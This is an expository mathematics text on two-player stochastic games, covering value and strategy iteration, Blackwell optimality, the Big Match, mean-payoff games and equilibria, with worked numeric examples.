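Shapley's general theorem requires randomized strategies because some matrix games, such as matching pennies, have no optimal deterministic strategy. In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, and choosing randomly gives that player a weighted average of the values of the available actions. Some action is always at least as good for the player as this average, so the player doesn't need to randomize.

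Raghavan gives an example of a game with simultaneous moves in which both players must randomise. It has γ = 1/2 and one state with a choice, where each player picks option A or option B.

| | player 2 picks A | player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 picks A** | cost 3, play again | cost 0, no further costs |
| **player 1 picks B** | cost 0, no further costs | cost 1, play again |

If v is the value of this state, the table for the one-shot game has the entries 3 + ½v and 1 + ½v on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The value of such a table is the product of the diagonal entries divided by their sum, so v has to satisfy

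v = (3 + ½v)(1 + ½v)/(4 + v).

The positive solution is (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.07. Applying the operator repeatedly from 0 gives 0.75, then about 0.977 and 1.043. At the fixed point, each player picks A with probability (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303, every time.

The value of this game is irrational, although the costs, probabilities and discount factor are all rational. This cannot happen in a turn-based game. Some positional profile has the value vector v*, so the entries of v* are the solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Solving such a system requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the solution is rational. Raghavan lists turn-based games among several classes with this property.

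A stochastic game may have some states where only one player has a choice and others where both do. Shapley's theorem then gives optimal stationary strategies that randomise only in the states where both players have a choice.

### Computing the value by repeating T

The proof also gives a method for approximating v*, called value iteration, which starts with any vector and applies T repeatedly until the result hardly changes. For the running example, starting from (0, 0) gives the following results.

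| Applications of T | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.625 | 5.625 | 0.375 |

The best actions, "leave" and "hold", both lead to state 2, so each application makes the error in each state half the old error in state 2. The two errors are therefore equal from the first application on, and each further application halves them. After ten applications, the error in each state is 6/1,024, or about 0.006.

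Hansen and colleagues give the general bound. If uᵏ is the vector after k applications of T, starting from u⁰, then

‖uᵏ − v*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖u⁰ − v*‖.

Since v* is a fixed point, each application multiplies the distance to it by at most γ. If u⁰ = 0 and no cost exceeds M in absolute value, the error after k applications is at most γᵏM/(1 − γ), a bound we can compute in advance. In the example, the bound is 8/2ᵏ and the actual error is 6/2ᵏ.

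The number of applications needed grows as γ approaches 1. Making the bound ten times smaller takes between three and four applications if γ = 0.5, but about 230 if γ = 0.99.

Hansen and colleagues stop the procedure when two successive vectors differ by less than a chosen number ε in every entry. This doesn't mean that the error is less than ε. By the contraction inequality, ‖uᵏ − v*‖ is at most γ‖uᵏ⁻¹ − v*‖, and uᵏ⁻¹ is no further from v* than the last change plus the remaining error. Rearranging gives

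‖uᵏ − v*‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ‖uᵏ − uᵏ⁻¹‖.

In the example, γ/(1 − γ) is 1, so the error is at most the size of the last change. The fourth application changes both entries by 0.375, which is exactly the remaining error. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 99, and a last change of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.099. To ensure an error below δ, we can stop once the last change is less than δ(1 − γ)/γ.

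Applying T repeatedly to two starting vectors can also bound v* from both sides. If the first application of T does not lower any entry, no later application does either, because T preserves inequalities between vectors. The sequence therefore approaches v* from below. If the first application does not raise any entry, the sequence approaches v* from above. In the example, the sequence from (0, 0) stays below v*, and the one from (8, 20/3) stays above it. After four applications, the second sequence is at about (4.08, 6.08), so v*(1) lies between 3.625 and 4.08 and v*(2) between 5.625 and 6.08.

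A good approximation of v* also gives good strategies. Suppose that u differs from v* by at most δ in every entry, and that each player chooses the actions that are best according to u. The error in u changes the difference between the values of two actions by at most 2γδ, so each chosen action is within 2γδ of the best one according to v*. By Sorin's result, each player's strategy then guarantees a value within 2γδ/(1 − γ) of v*.

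If 2γδ is smaller than the absolute value of every nonzero modified cost at v*, the chosen profile is exactly optimal. In the example, the smallest of these absolute values is 0.5, for "gamble", so the bound ensures the right choices once δ is less than 0.5, which happens after the fourth application. The vector (1, 3) already leads to "leave" and "hold". We can confirm that this profile is optimal without knowing v*, by computing its exact value vector and applying the modified-cost test.

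As Raghavan remarks, value iteration (Shapley's algorithm) does not use the information in the optimal strategies of the one-shot games it solves at each round.

### From one-player games to two-player games

Gimbert and Zielonka give a different proof of the turn-based theorem that uses neither T nor a value for each state. They start with a fixed rule for ranking the possible outcomes of play, such as the expected discounted cost. Suppose that, under this rule, the player has an optimal positional strategy in every one-player game, whether the player wants high or low outcomes. They prove that both players then have optimal positional strategies in every two-player turn-based game with the same rule. The games must have finitely many states and actions, and the two players must have opposite preferences.

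For discounted costs, the earlier splicing and n-step arguments show that one-player games have optimal positional strategies. Together with this theorem, that result implies that every turn-based stochastic game has an optimal profile.

Gimbert and Zielonka use a construction they call the split of a game at a state. In the split game, each of the other states includes the last action taken in the chosen state.

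Split the game at state 1, where player 1 can stay or leave. State 2 becomes two states, one for when player 1 last stayed and one for when player 1 last left. Now solve two smaller games:

- If "stay" is player 1's only action, only player 2 has a choice, and player 2 should gamble.
- If "leave" is player 1's only action, player 2 should hold.

Player 2 can combine the two answers by gambling if player 1 last stayed and holding if player 1 last left. This strategy needs memory in the original game, but it is positional in the split game because the state there includes player 1's last choice.

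When player 2 uses this strategy, player 1 faces a one-player game and therefore has an optimal positional reply, which takes the same action at every visit to state 1. Player 1 pays 8 by always staying and 4 by always leaving, so the best reply from state 1 is to leave. Player 2's strategy therefore guarantees at least 4 from state 1. Player 1 can guarantee paying at most 4 by always leaving, so "leave" is optimal there.

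If the game starts in state 2, player 2 must act before player 1 has made a choice. Player 2 should start as if player 1 had just left, and hold, which gives 6. If player 2 instead started as if player 1 had stayed, player 2 would gamble until the game reached state 1, and would get only 16/3 against a player who leaves.

This argument gives player 1 a positional optimal strategy, but the optimal strategy it gives player 2 uses memory. Splitting the game at state 2 instead reverses the roles and gives player 2 the positional optimal strategy "hold". By the exchange argument, "leave" and "hold" together form an optimal profile. In larger games, the same reasoning works by induction. If a state has several actions, fixing one of them produces a game with fewer actions, for which the theorem already holds.

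This method applies to some outcomes for which T is not a contraction. In a mean-payoff game, the players care about the long-run average payment per step. In a parity game, each state has a whole-number priority, and the winner depends on whether the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. Optimal positional strategies exist in the one-player versions of both games, so they exist in the two-player versions too. Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem also allows rankings in which some outcomes are incomparable. Unlike Shapley's proof, it gives no equation for v* or error bound, and it does not cover simultaneous moves.

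To use the theorem, we first have to prove the one-player result. Gimbert showed that a player who maximises a payoff always has an optimal positional strategy in the one-player game if the payoff does not depend on any finite number of initial steps, and if interleaving two infinite sequences of steps never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two. Parity games satisfy this condition for both players. Discounted costs do not, because the first step affects the total, but the earlier arguments cover them.

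Some one-player games have no optimal positional strategy. Gimbert and Zielonka describe an example by Florian Horn, in which a player repeatedly chooses between "idle" and "try". Each try produces a 1 or a 2, each with probability 1/2. The player wins if a 1 appears at least once and a 2 never appears. The best plan is to try once and then stay idle, which wins with probability 1/2. But a player without memory cannot tell whether they have already tried. If this player tries with any fixed positive probability, a 2 eventually appears, and if they never try, a 1 never appears. Every stationary strategy therefore wins with probability 0.

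The assumption can also fail because the ranking leaves too many outcomes incomparable. Suppose a player prefers one sequence of rewards to another if its running total is at least as high from some step onwards. The player must choose between repeating the rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 forever and repeating 1, 0, 0, 1 forever. One step into each cycle, the second running total is higher by 1, and three steps in, the first is higher by 1. Neither total stays at least as high as the other, so neither choice is optimal.

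## What happens when an assumption is dropped

Shapley's theorem gives every turn-based stochastic game an optimal profile of positional strategies. It assumes that the players move in turn, discount later costs, have exactly opposed interests and choose from finitely many actions. If one of these assumptions is dropped, part of the conclusion may fail, and a different theorem applies.

### Both players move at once

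Shapley's general theorem allows simultaneous moves, but players may then need to randomise to play optimally. This can happen in a game with γ = 1/2 and one state, in which each player picks A or B without seeing the other's choice.

| | player 2 picks A | player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 picks A** | cost 1, play again | cost 0, no further costs |
| **player 1 picks B** | cost 0, no further costs | cost 1, no further costs |

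Player 1 wants the two choices to differ. As in matching pennies, if neither player randomises, the two guaranteed values differ, because player 1 can guarantee only that player 2 receives at most 1, and player 2 can guarantee only that it receives at least 0.

Randomising closes this gap. Let v be the value of the state, and suppose player 1 picks A with probability x. The expected cost is x(1 + ½v) if player 2 picks A and 1 − x if player 2 picks B. The two are equal when x = 1/(2 + ½v), so v must satisfy

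v = (1 + ½v)/(2 + ½v), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0.

The positive solution, v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.562, is irrational, like the value of Raghavan's example. Each player picks A with probability 1 − v ≈ 0.438 at every step.

A formula of Shapley and Snow, restated in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, shows why irrational values appear. The value of a matrix game is the determinant of some square submatrix of its table, divided by the sum of that submatrix's cofactors (the signed determinants left after deleting one row and one column). Here the determinant is 1 + ½v and the cofactors add up to 2 + ½v, so the equation for v is quadratic. If each player has r actions, the equation for v in a one-state game can have degree up to r. In a turn-based game, the only square submatrices are single entries, so the equations are linear and, as before, rational data give rational values.

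### Discount factors close to 1

Discounting makes the Shapley operator bring any two estimates of the value function closer together. At γ = 1 it may not, so the proof fails. We first let γ approach 1 to see which results still hold.

Suppose "leave" costs 5 in the running example, where it originally cost 1. Consider the profile (stay, gamble) for any γ. Staying forever costs v(1) = 4/(1 − γ), and subtracting the two value equations gives v(1) − v(2) = 2/(2 − γ). The modified cost of "leave" is therefore

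5 + γv(2) − v(1) = 5 − (1 − γ)v(1) − γ(v(1) − v(2)) = (2 − 3γ)/(2 − γ).

This is positive if γ is below 2/3, so player 1 should stay, and negative if γ is above 2/3, so player 1 should leave. Player 2 should gamble in both cases. Leaving costs 1 more than staying at first, but it takes the game to state 2, where each step costs 3 instead of 4, and these later savings outweigh the initial cost when γ is large enough.

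A profile is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ above some number less than 1. In the example, (leave, gamble) is Blackwell optimal because it is optimal for every γ above 2/3. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such strategies exist in Markov decision processes. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* credits the existence result for turn-based games to Liggett and Lippman (1969).

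The proof solves the linear equations for the value vector of a positional profile, which gives each entry as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many positional profiles, there is a threshold below 1 above which the order of their entries never changes. A profile that is optimal for one γ between this threshold and 1 is therefore optimal for all of them.

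### How close to 1 is close enough?

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, for every discount factor γ above it, every optimal profile is also Blackwell optimal. In the example it is 2/3. Given an upper bound on the threshold, one can find a Blackwell-optimal profile by solving the discounted game for any γ above that bound.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, bound the threshold using three numbers. These are the number of states n, the largest absolute cost W, where all costs are integers, and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. If the game has no chance moves, the threshold is at most

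1 − 1/(24W × C(2n, n)),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. With ten states and costs up to 4, this is about 1 − 1/17.7 million. They have a separate bound for games with chance moves, and for the two-state example it gives 1 − 1/3,840, far above the true threshold of 2/3.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds* (2026) comes much closer by comparing only profiles that differ in one state. The paper substitutes γ = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is an interest rate. In the example, the modified cost of "leave" becomes (2ρ − 1)/(2ρ + 1), which has the same sign as the polynomial 2ρ − 1. The root of this polynomial, ρ = 1/2, corresponds to γ = 2/3.

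In general, the threshold corresponds to a positive root of some polynomial of this kind, with integer coefficients and degree at most n − 1, and the paper bounds the coefficients. For every game with two states, costs up to 5 and probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, the polynomial is b₀ + b₁ρ with |b₁| ≤ 20. A positive root requires b₀ to be nonzero, so |b₀| ≥ 1 and the root is at least 1/20. The threshold is therefore at most 20/21, or about 0.952.

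Some thresholds are extremely close to 1, as in a one-player example from the same paper with simple numbers filled in. Player 1 stands at the foot of a ladder and can rest for a reward of 0 or try to climb for a reward of −1. Reaching the top takes 19 successful moves in a row. Each move succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure returns player 1 to the foot. At the top, player 1 receives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

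An attempt to climb to the top succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁹ = 1/524,288, and the reward there is worth about 1/(1 − γ). Climbing is worthwhile only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 524,000. This game has 20 states, and each additional state roughly doubles this threshold.

### Long-run average cost

Without discounting, a player's total cost may be infinite, but the average cost per step over the first n steps stays bounded, so the players can compare long-run averages instead. If the average does not converge as n grows, the definition uses its upper or lower limit.

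The average is easy to compute for a positional profile. Under (leave, gamble), the game spends one third of its steps in state 1 and two thirds in state 2. If "leave" still costs 5, the average cost is 5/3 + 2 = 11/3 from either start. The other profiles give the following averages.

| | player 2 holds | player 2 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 stays** | (4, 3) | (4, 4) |
| **player 1 leaves** | (3, 3) | (11/3, 11/3) |

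The optimal profile is (leave, gamble), the same as for discount factors above 2/3.

In general, a Blackwell-optimal profile is also optimal for average costs. For any positional profile, (1 − γ) times the discounted value approaches the average cost as γ approaches 1. In the example, the scaled values are about (3.76, 3.62) for γ = 0.9 and (3.68, 3.66) for γ = 0.99. The inequalities that make a profile Blackwell-optimal still hold when they are multiplied by 1 − γ and γ approaches 1, so no player can lower or raise the average cost in their favor by switching to another positional strategy. Switching to a strategy with memory doesn't help either, because a player whose opponent's strategy is fixed faces only chance, and Flesch and colleagues note that such a player always has an optimal stationary strategy.

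Every finite turn-based game with average costs has positional strategies that are optimal from every starting state. Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem implies this existence result. In *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2015) credit the result to Gillette (1957) and to Liggett and Lippman, who repaired a mistake in Gillette's proof.

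Strategy profiles with the same average cost can have different discounted costs. If "leave" costs 6, both (stay, gamble) and (leave, gamble) have an average cost of 4 from every start, and both are optimal for average cost. But the discounted cost from state 1 is higher by 4/(2 + γ) if player 1 leaves, so leaving is worse for every γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, this difference approaches 4/3, which averages to zero over infinitely many steps.

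Gaubert and colleagues study d-sensitive optimality, a series of criteria between average optimality and Blackwell optimality. To test a profile, we measure how much worse off a player becomes by deviating, counting an improvement as negative. We multiply this difference by (1 − γ)⁻ᵈ and require its limit as γ approaches 1 to be at least 0. For d = −1, this is average optimality, and leaving at a cost of 6 passes because 4/3 × (1 − γ) shrinks to zero. For d = 0, leaving fails because switching to "stay" saves 4/3. With higher values of d, the test detects smaller differences, and a profile that passes for every d is Blackwell optimal.

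### The Big Match

When a game has both average costs and simultaneous moves, a player may have no optimal strategy. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957 and Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968. At each step, player 1 chooses left or right while player 2 decides whether to wait or stop.

| | player 2 waits | player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 shows left** | cost 0, play again | cost 1 at every step forever |
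| **player 1 shows right** | cost 1, play again | cost 0 at every step forever |

Player 2 is in effect predicting player 1's choice. Waiting is a prediction of right, stopping is a prediction of left, and a correct prediction earns 1. But player 2 can predict left only once, because the result of that step then repeats forever.

Player 1 can toss a fair coin at every step to choose between left and right, which makes player 2's expected payoff 1/2 per step whatever player 2 does. But no stationary strategy guarantees player 2 more than 0. If player 2 never stops, player 1 can always show left, and player 2 receives 0. If player 2 stops with the same positive probability at every step, player 1 can always show right, and player 2 will eventually stop and receive 0 forever.

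Counting steps doesn't help player 2. If the probability of stopping depends on the time but not on what player 1 has done, the probability that player 2 stops at some point after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. Player 1 can show right until this probability is tiny and left from then on. As Flesch and colleagues point out, player 2 then either stops while player 1 is showing right or almost certainly never stops, and receives an average payoff close to 0 in both cases.

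Player 2 needs to remember player 1's choices. In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, player 2 counts how many more times player 1 has shown right than left. If this difference is k, player 2 stops with probability 1/(k + N)², where N is a fixed number. Choosing N = 5, for example, guarantees an average of at least 0.4:

- If player 1 always shows left, the probabilities of stopping are 1/25, 1/16, 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Player 2 is sure to stop within five steps and receives 1 forever.
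- If player 1 always shows right, the probabilities shrink so quickly that player 2 never stops with probability 4/5. The expected average is therefore 0.8.
- If player 1 alternates between left and right, starting with left, the probabilities of stopping alternate between 1/25 and 1/16. Player 2 eventually stops, and does so on a left with probability 0.4.

Player 2 can guarantee at least 1/2 − 1/(2N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. So the value is 1/2, but player 2 cannot guarantee exactly 1/2. Flesch and colleagues prove that a player who has an optimal strategy of any kind also has stationary strategies that are as close to optimal as desired. In the Big Match, player 2 has no such stationary strategies, and therefore no optimal strategy.

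Shapley's theorem still applies to the Big Match with discounting. The value is 1/2 per step for every discount factor γ, and player 2's optimal strategy is to stop with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at every step. This probability is 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. Because it depends on γ, no stationary strategy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1, so player 2 has no Blackwell-optimal strategy. As γ approaches 1, the optimal strategy converges to never stopping, which guarantees player 2 only 0.

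Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that every finite simultaneous-move game with average costs still has a value. For every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that guarantees the value to within ε, both in the infinite game and in every finite game that is long enough. The value is the limit of the discounted values per step as γ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg had proved in 1976 that this limit exists.

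In Mertens and Neyman's strategies for the undiscounted game, the player divides the game into blocks and keeps a running score of how well the payoffs so far compare with the value. In each block, the player uses an optimal strategy for a discounted game, with a discount factor that makes the player more patient when the score is higher. In the Big Match, player 2 similarly stops less often when waiting has gone well.

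### Values that do not give strategies

In a discounted turn-based game, the value vector v* is enough to find an optimal profile, since each player can choose any action that is best according to v*. Without discounting, a profile chosen this way may not be optimal, even with one player.

Suppose a player wants to reach a target and can either wait or go. Going reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses for good. Waiting leaves the player in the same state, which has value 1/2. Both actions therefore have the same expected value, but a player who always waits never reaches the target.

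The optimality equation, v = max(v, ½), also doesn't determine the value here, because every number from ½ to 1 satisfies it. If we discount the reward by γ for each step the player takes to reach the target, the equation becomes v = max(γv, γ/2). Its only solution is γ/2, and waiting is strictly worse than going.

A small game with average costs and no chance moves shows how this affects two players. Player 1 controls state a and player 2 controls state b. Each player can stay in their own state or move to the other. Moving from a to b costs −1, so player 1 receives 1. Staying in either state or moving from b to a costs 0.

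If player 2 always stays in b, player 1 can collect 1 at most once, so the average is 0. Player 1 can also guarantee 0 by staying in a, so both states have value 0. If player 1 stays in a, player 2 can move to a without changing the average, so moving is a best reply to an optimal strategy. But moving is not optimal, because if player 1 moves too, the players go back and forth forever and player 1 receives 1 every two steps, which gives an average cost of −1/2.

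In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) use a game of this form to show that a best reply to an optimal strategy may not be optimal. With discounting, such a reply is always optimal. The profile in which player 1 stays and player 2 moves is not optimal either, even though its average payoff equals the game's value from both states. With discounting, any profile that achieves the value from every state is optimal.

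When the values are already known, finding optimal strategies in a discounted game takes a number of operations proportional to the size of the game. In a mean-payoff game without chance moves, finding them is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as solving the game without knowing the values, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for solving these games. Marcello Mamino had already proved a similar result for games with chance moves, but that proof relied on the chance moves.

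Dorfman and Zwick turn any mean-payoff game G into a larger one whose values are all 0. Knowing the values of the larger game therefore gives no new information. The construction has three steps:

1. After every move, let player 2 jump to any state at a very large one-time loss. A single jump doesn't change the long-run average, so player 2 can always jump to the best state and follow an optimal strategy from there. Repeated jumps would ruin the average. Every state now has the highest value in G, an unknown number μ.
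2. Make a copy of this new game in which the players swap roles and every cost changes sign. Every state in the copy has value −μ.
3. Combine the two games by alternating between them, one move in each. Every state then has value (μ − μ)/2 = 0.

If an algorithm could quickly find optimal strategies from known values, we could run it on the combined game. Its answer would be hard to turn into strategies for G, because a player's choice in one game may depend on the current state of the other. Dorfman and Zwick solve this by removing actions one at a time and checking whether all the values remain 0. Once they know μ and some of the states with this value, they remove those states and repeat the process on the rest of G.

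They also show that finding one player's optimal strategy remains hard even if the other player's is known. If every value in a game is 0, we can add an exit from each of player 1's states to a place where every cost is 0. Always exiting is then optimal for player 1, but knowing this doesn't help us find an optimal strategy for player 2. Any optimal strategy for player 2 in the game with exits is also optimal in the original game.

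The values leave out one-time gains and losses along the way. A second number for each state, called its bias, records these. In the small game, the biases can be −1 for a and 0 for b. Both of player 2's actions have cost 0, but staying leads to a state with bias 0 and moving leads to one with bias −1, so player 2 should stay. Once the values and suitable biases are known, finding optimal strategies is easy again.

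### Players whose interests are not opposed

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind several firms competing for a market, each making a new decision every period. One firm's gain need not be another's loss, so the game is not zero-sum. One number per state is then no longer enough to describe every player's prospects. Fink and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium in stationary strategies still exists. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, describe the theorem as covering discounted games with any finite number of players. But the players may have to randomise, even if they move in turn.

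*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman) gives a two-state example with γ = 3/4 and no chance moves. Both players now want to receive as much as possible.

| State | Who moves | Action | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | state 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | state 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | state 2 |
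| 2 | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | state 1 |

The next table shows player 1's total payoff from state 1, followed by player 2's total payoff from state 2, for each positional profile.

| | player 2 keeps | player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 keeps** | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **player 1 sends** | 9, 4 | 0, 36/7 |

Player 1 should send if player 2 keeps, and keep if player 2 sends. Player 2 should keep if player 1 keeps, and send if player 1 sends, because 36/7 is about 5.14. So one player always wants to switch, as in matching pennies, even though each player sees everything the other has done.

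The only stationary equilibrium is for player 1 to send with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player is then indifferent between sending and keeping. Player 1 receives a total of 4 from state 1 and 16/3 from state 2, while player 2 receives 16/3 from state 1 and 4 from state 2. If player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept, player 1 would receive 9 and 12 from states 1 and 2, and player 2 would receive 6 and 4. This would be better for player 1 and no worse for player 2, but player 2 would then gain by sending.

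In a zero-sum game, a player who is indifferent between two actions can choose either, because the opponent is indifferent too. Here, player 1 is indifferent in state 1, but player 2 receives 6 in total if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps. The probability that player 1 sends therefore affects whether player 2 wants to return to state 1.

This also makes it impossible to recover the equilibrium from the action values. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every two-state game of this kind there is another with the same action values but a different equilibrium. Value iteration works with action values, and in their example it never converges to the equilibrium values, no matter how it breaks ties.

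They also ran value iteration on randomly generated turn-based games with two to five states and two to ten actions. About half of the games in which it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. But in 99.99 per cent of the games, value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps. Such a cycle can give a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary strategies.

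Equilibria of the same game can also have different value vectors. If we change the example so that player 1 receives 3 when player 2 sends and 0 when player 2 keeps, each player can either keep 1 or give the other 3. If both always keep, player 1 receives 4 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. If both always send, player 1 receives 36/7 from state 1 and 48/7 from state 2. Both profiles are equilibria, and by symmetry player 2 also does better when both send. As in Battle of the Sexes, the strategies of the two equilibria are not interchangeable.

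With average payoffs, an exact equilibrium may not exist. Flesch and Solan credit Nicolas Vieille with proving that every finite two-player game has approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In 2022, they reported that the corresponding result for three or more players was known only in special cases.

### Infinitely many actions

An optimal counter-strategy may not exist if a state has infinitely many actions. Suppose player 1 controls the only state of a game with discount factor γ = 1/2 and has an action for every positive whole number n. Action n gives player 1 a reward of −1/n, and the game stays in the same state. Always taking action n gives a total discounted reward of −2/n, so player 1 can get as close to 0 as desired. But every action has a negative reward, so no strategy achieves 0 and player 1 has no optimal counter-strategy.

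The game still has a value as long as the costs are bounded. We can replace the minimum in the Shapley operator by the greatest lower bound and the maximum by the least upper bound. The operator is still a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which is 0 in this example. If there are finitely many states, each player can choose an action in each state whose value is within ε(1 − γ) of the best value there. By Sorin's bound on small mistakes, the resulting positional strategy is within ε of optimal from every starting state. In the example, always taking action 200 costs 0.01.

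Adding an action with cost 0 gives player 1 an optimal strategy again. More generally, if the actions in each state form a compact set (a closed and bounded interval, for example) and costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, some action attains each minimum and maximum. Positional strategies that choose these actions at the fixed point are then exactly optimal, as in the finite case.

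If the players move simultaneously and have infinitely many actions, the game may have no value. Suppose each player names a whole number, the player with the smaller number pays 1 to the other, and the game ends. Even if player 1 randomises, player 2 can name a number so large that player 1's is almost certainly smaller, and the same holds with the players swapped. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee a cost below 1, and player 2 cannot guarantee a payment above −1.

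Compact action sets also help when the players' interests are not opposed, but the subgame perfect equilibria that Mertens and Parthasarathy obtain are not necessarily stationary. Each player's choice depends on the current state and on the payoffs that all players currently expect from the rest of the game.

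## Finding an optimal profile

Every turn-based stochastic game has an optimal profile, which can be found by trying profiles one by one with the modified-cost test. However, if each player controls ten states with three actions each, there are 3²⁰ profiles, or about 3.5 billion. Value iteration avoids this search by applying the Shapley operator repeatedly, but it approaches v* slowly when γ is close to 1. Strategy iteration produces a sequence of profiles, each with a lower cost to player 1 than the one before.

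### Strategy iteration

The method starts with any positional strategy π₁ of player 1 and repeats four steps.

1. Find an optimal counter-strategy π₂ of player 2 against π₁.
2. Compute the value vector of (π₁, π₂) and the modified costs of player 1's actions.
3. In each of player 1's states, switch to the action with the lowest modified cost if that cost is negative. Otherwise keep the current action.
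4. If nothing changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the new strategy.

Suppose player 1 starts with "stay" in the running example. Player 2's optimal counter-strategy is to gamble, which gives the value vector (8, 20/3). The modified cost of "leave" is −11/3, so player 1 switches to "leave". Player 2's optimal counter-strategy is now to hold, which gives the value vector (4, 6). The modified cost of "stay" is 2, so player 1 keeps "leave" and the method stops at the optimal profile.

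The players can also swap roles. If player 2 starts with "gamble", player 1 answers with "leave", and the values are (3.6, 5.2). "Hold" has modified cost 0.4, which is good for player 2, so player 2 switches. Player 1 still leaves, and the method reaches (4, 6) again, this time from below, and stops.

Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, the one-player version of strategy iteration. Hansen and colleagues credit the version for discounted two-player games to Rao and co-authors, and note that Hoffman and Karp had earlier described a related algorithm for a somewhat different class of stochastic games.

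### Why the values fall at every round

Let π = (π₁, π₂) be the profile at the end of one round and π′ = (π₁′, π₂′) the profile at the end of the next. By the formula for the difference between two profiles,

vπ′ − vπ = (I − γPπ′)⁻¹ r,

where r holds the modified costs, measured under π, of the actions that π′ uses. Every entry of r is zero or negative:

- In player 1's states, π′ uses either the old action, with modified cost 0, or a new one with a negative modified cost.
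- In player 2's states, no action has a positive modified cost, because π₂ is an optimal counter-strategy to π₁. This includes whatever π₂′ chooses.

By the same argument as in the proof of the modified-cost test, no value rises, and the value of any state where player 1 switched falls by at least the absolute value of the new action's modified cost. In the running example, r is −11/3 in state 1 and −1/3 in state 2, and their values fall by 4 and 2/3 respectively.

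The value vector decreases each time player 1 changes strategy, so player 1 never returns to an earlier strategy. There are finitely many positional strategies, so the method stops. When it does, no action of player 1 has a negative modified cost and no action of player 2 has a positive one, so the profile is optimal.

This is a second proof that an optimal profile exists. It relies on the existence of optimal counter-strategies, which follows from splicing, but it does not use the Shapley operator or its fixed point.

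The value vector at each round gives the worst-case expected payoff of player 1's current strategy from each state, so player 1 can stop early and use the latest strategy with that guarantee.

### When both players switch at once

Each round solves a whole Markov decision process for player 2 because a simpler method can cycle through the same profiles forever. The simpler method computes the value vector of the current profile and lets both players switch to their best actions according to it.

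It does in the following game, with γ = 3/4. Two players share a token. At each step, whoever holds it pays 1 to the other player, then either keeps it or passes it on. A clock cycles through phases 1, 2 and 3, so there are six states, one for each combination of holder and phase. Both players should always pass the token, and the holder's net discounted payment is then 1 − 3/4 + 9/16 − … = 4/7.

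Suppose that both players instead keep the token in phase 1 and pass it in phases 2 and 3. Let h(1), h(2) and h(3) be the total that the holder pays when play starts in each phase. Then

h(1) = 1 + ¾h(2), h(2) = 1 − ¾h(3), h(3) = 1 − ¾h(1).

The solution is h(1) = 76/37, h(2) = 52/37 and h(3) = −20/37. Holding the token in phase 3 is profitable because the holder passes it to an opponent who then keeps it in phase 1.

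Each player now switches to the best actions according to these numbers. Having the token is good in phase 3 and bad in phases 1 and 2, so a player who holds it in phase 2 should keep it, and a player who holds it in phase 1 or 3 should pass it. After both players switch, the mistake has moved from phase 1 to phase 2.

| Round | Both players keep the token in | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
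| 1 | phase 1 | 2.05 | 1.41 | −0.54 |
| 2 | phase 2 | −0.54 | 2.05 | 1.41 |
| 3 | phase 3 | 1.41 | −0.54 | 2.05 |
| 4 | phase 1 | 2.05 | 1.41 | −0.54 |

The method never reaches the optimal profile. In every round, each player prepares to exploit a mistake that the other is correcting in that same round. The proof for strategy iteration does not apply because r now has negative entries in player 1's states and positive entries in player 2's, so the values can increase or decrease.

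Strategy iteration solves this game quickly. If player 1 keeps the token in phase 1, player 2's best reply is to pass in every phase. Against that reply, player 1 also does best to pass in every phase, and the next round confirms that this profile is optimal.

The cycle occurs when γ + γ² > 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.618. For smaller values, h(3) is positive, and both players switch to the optimal profile after one round.

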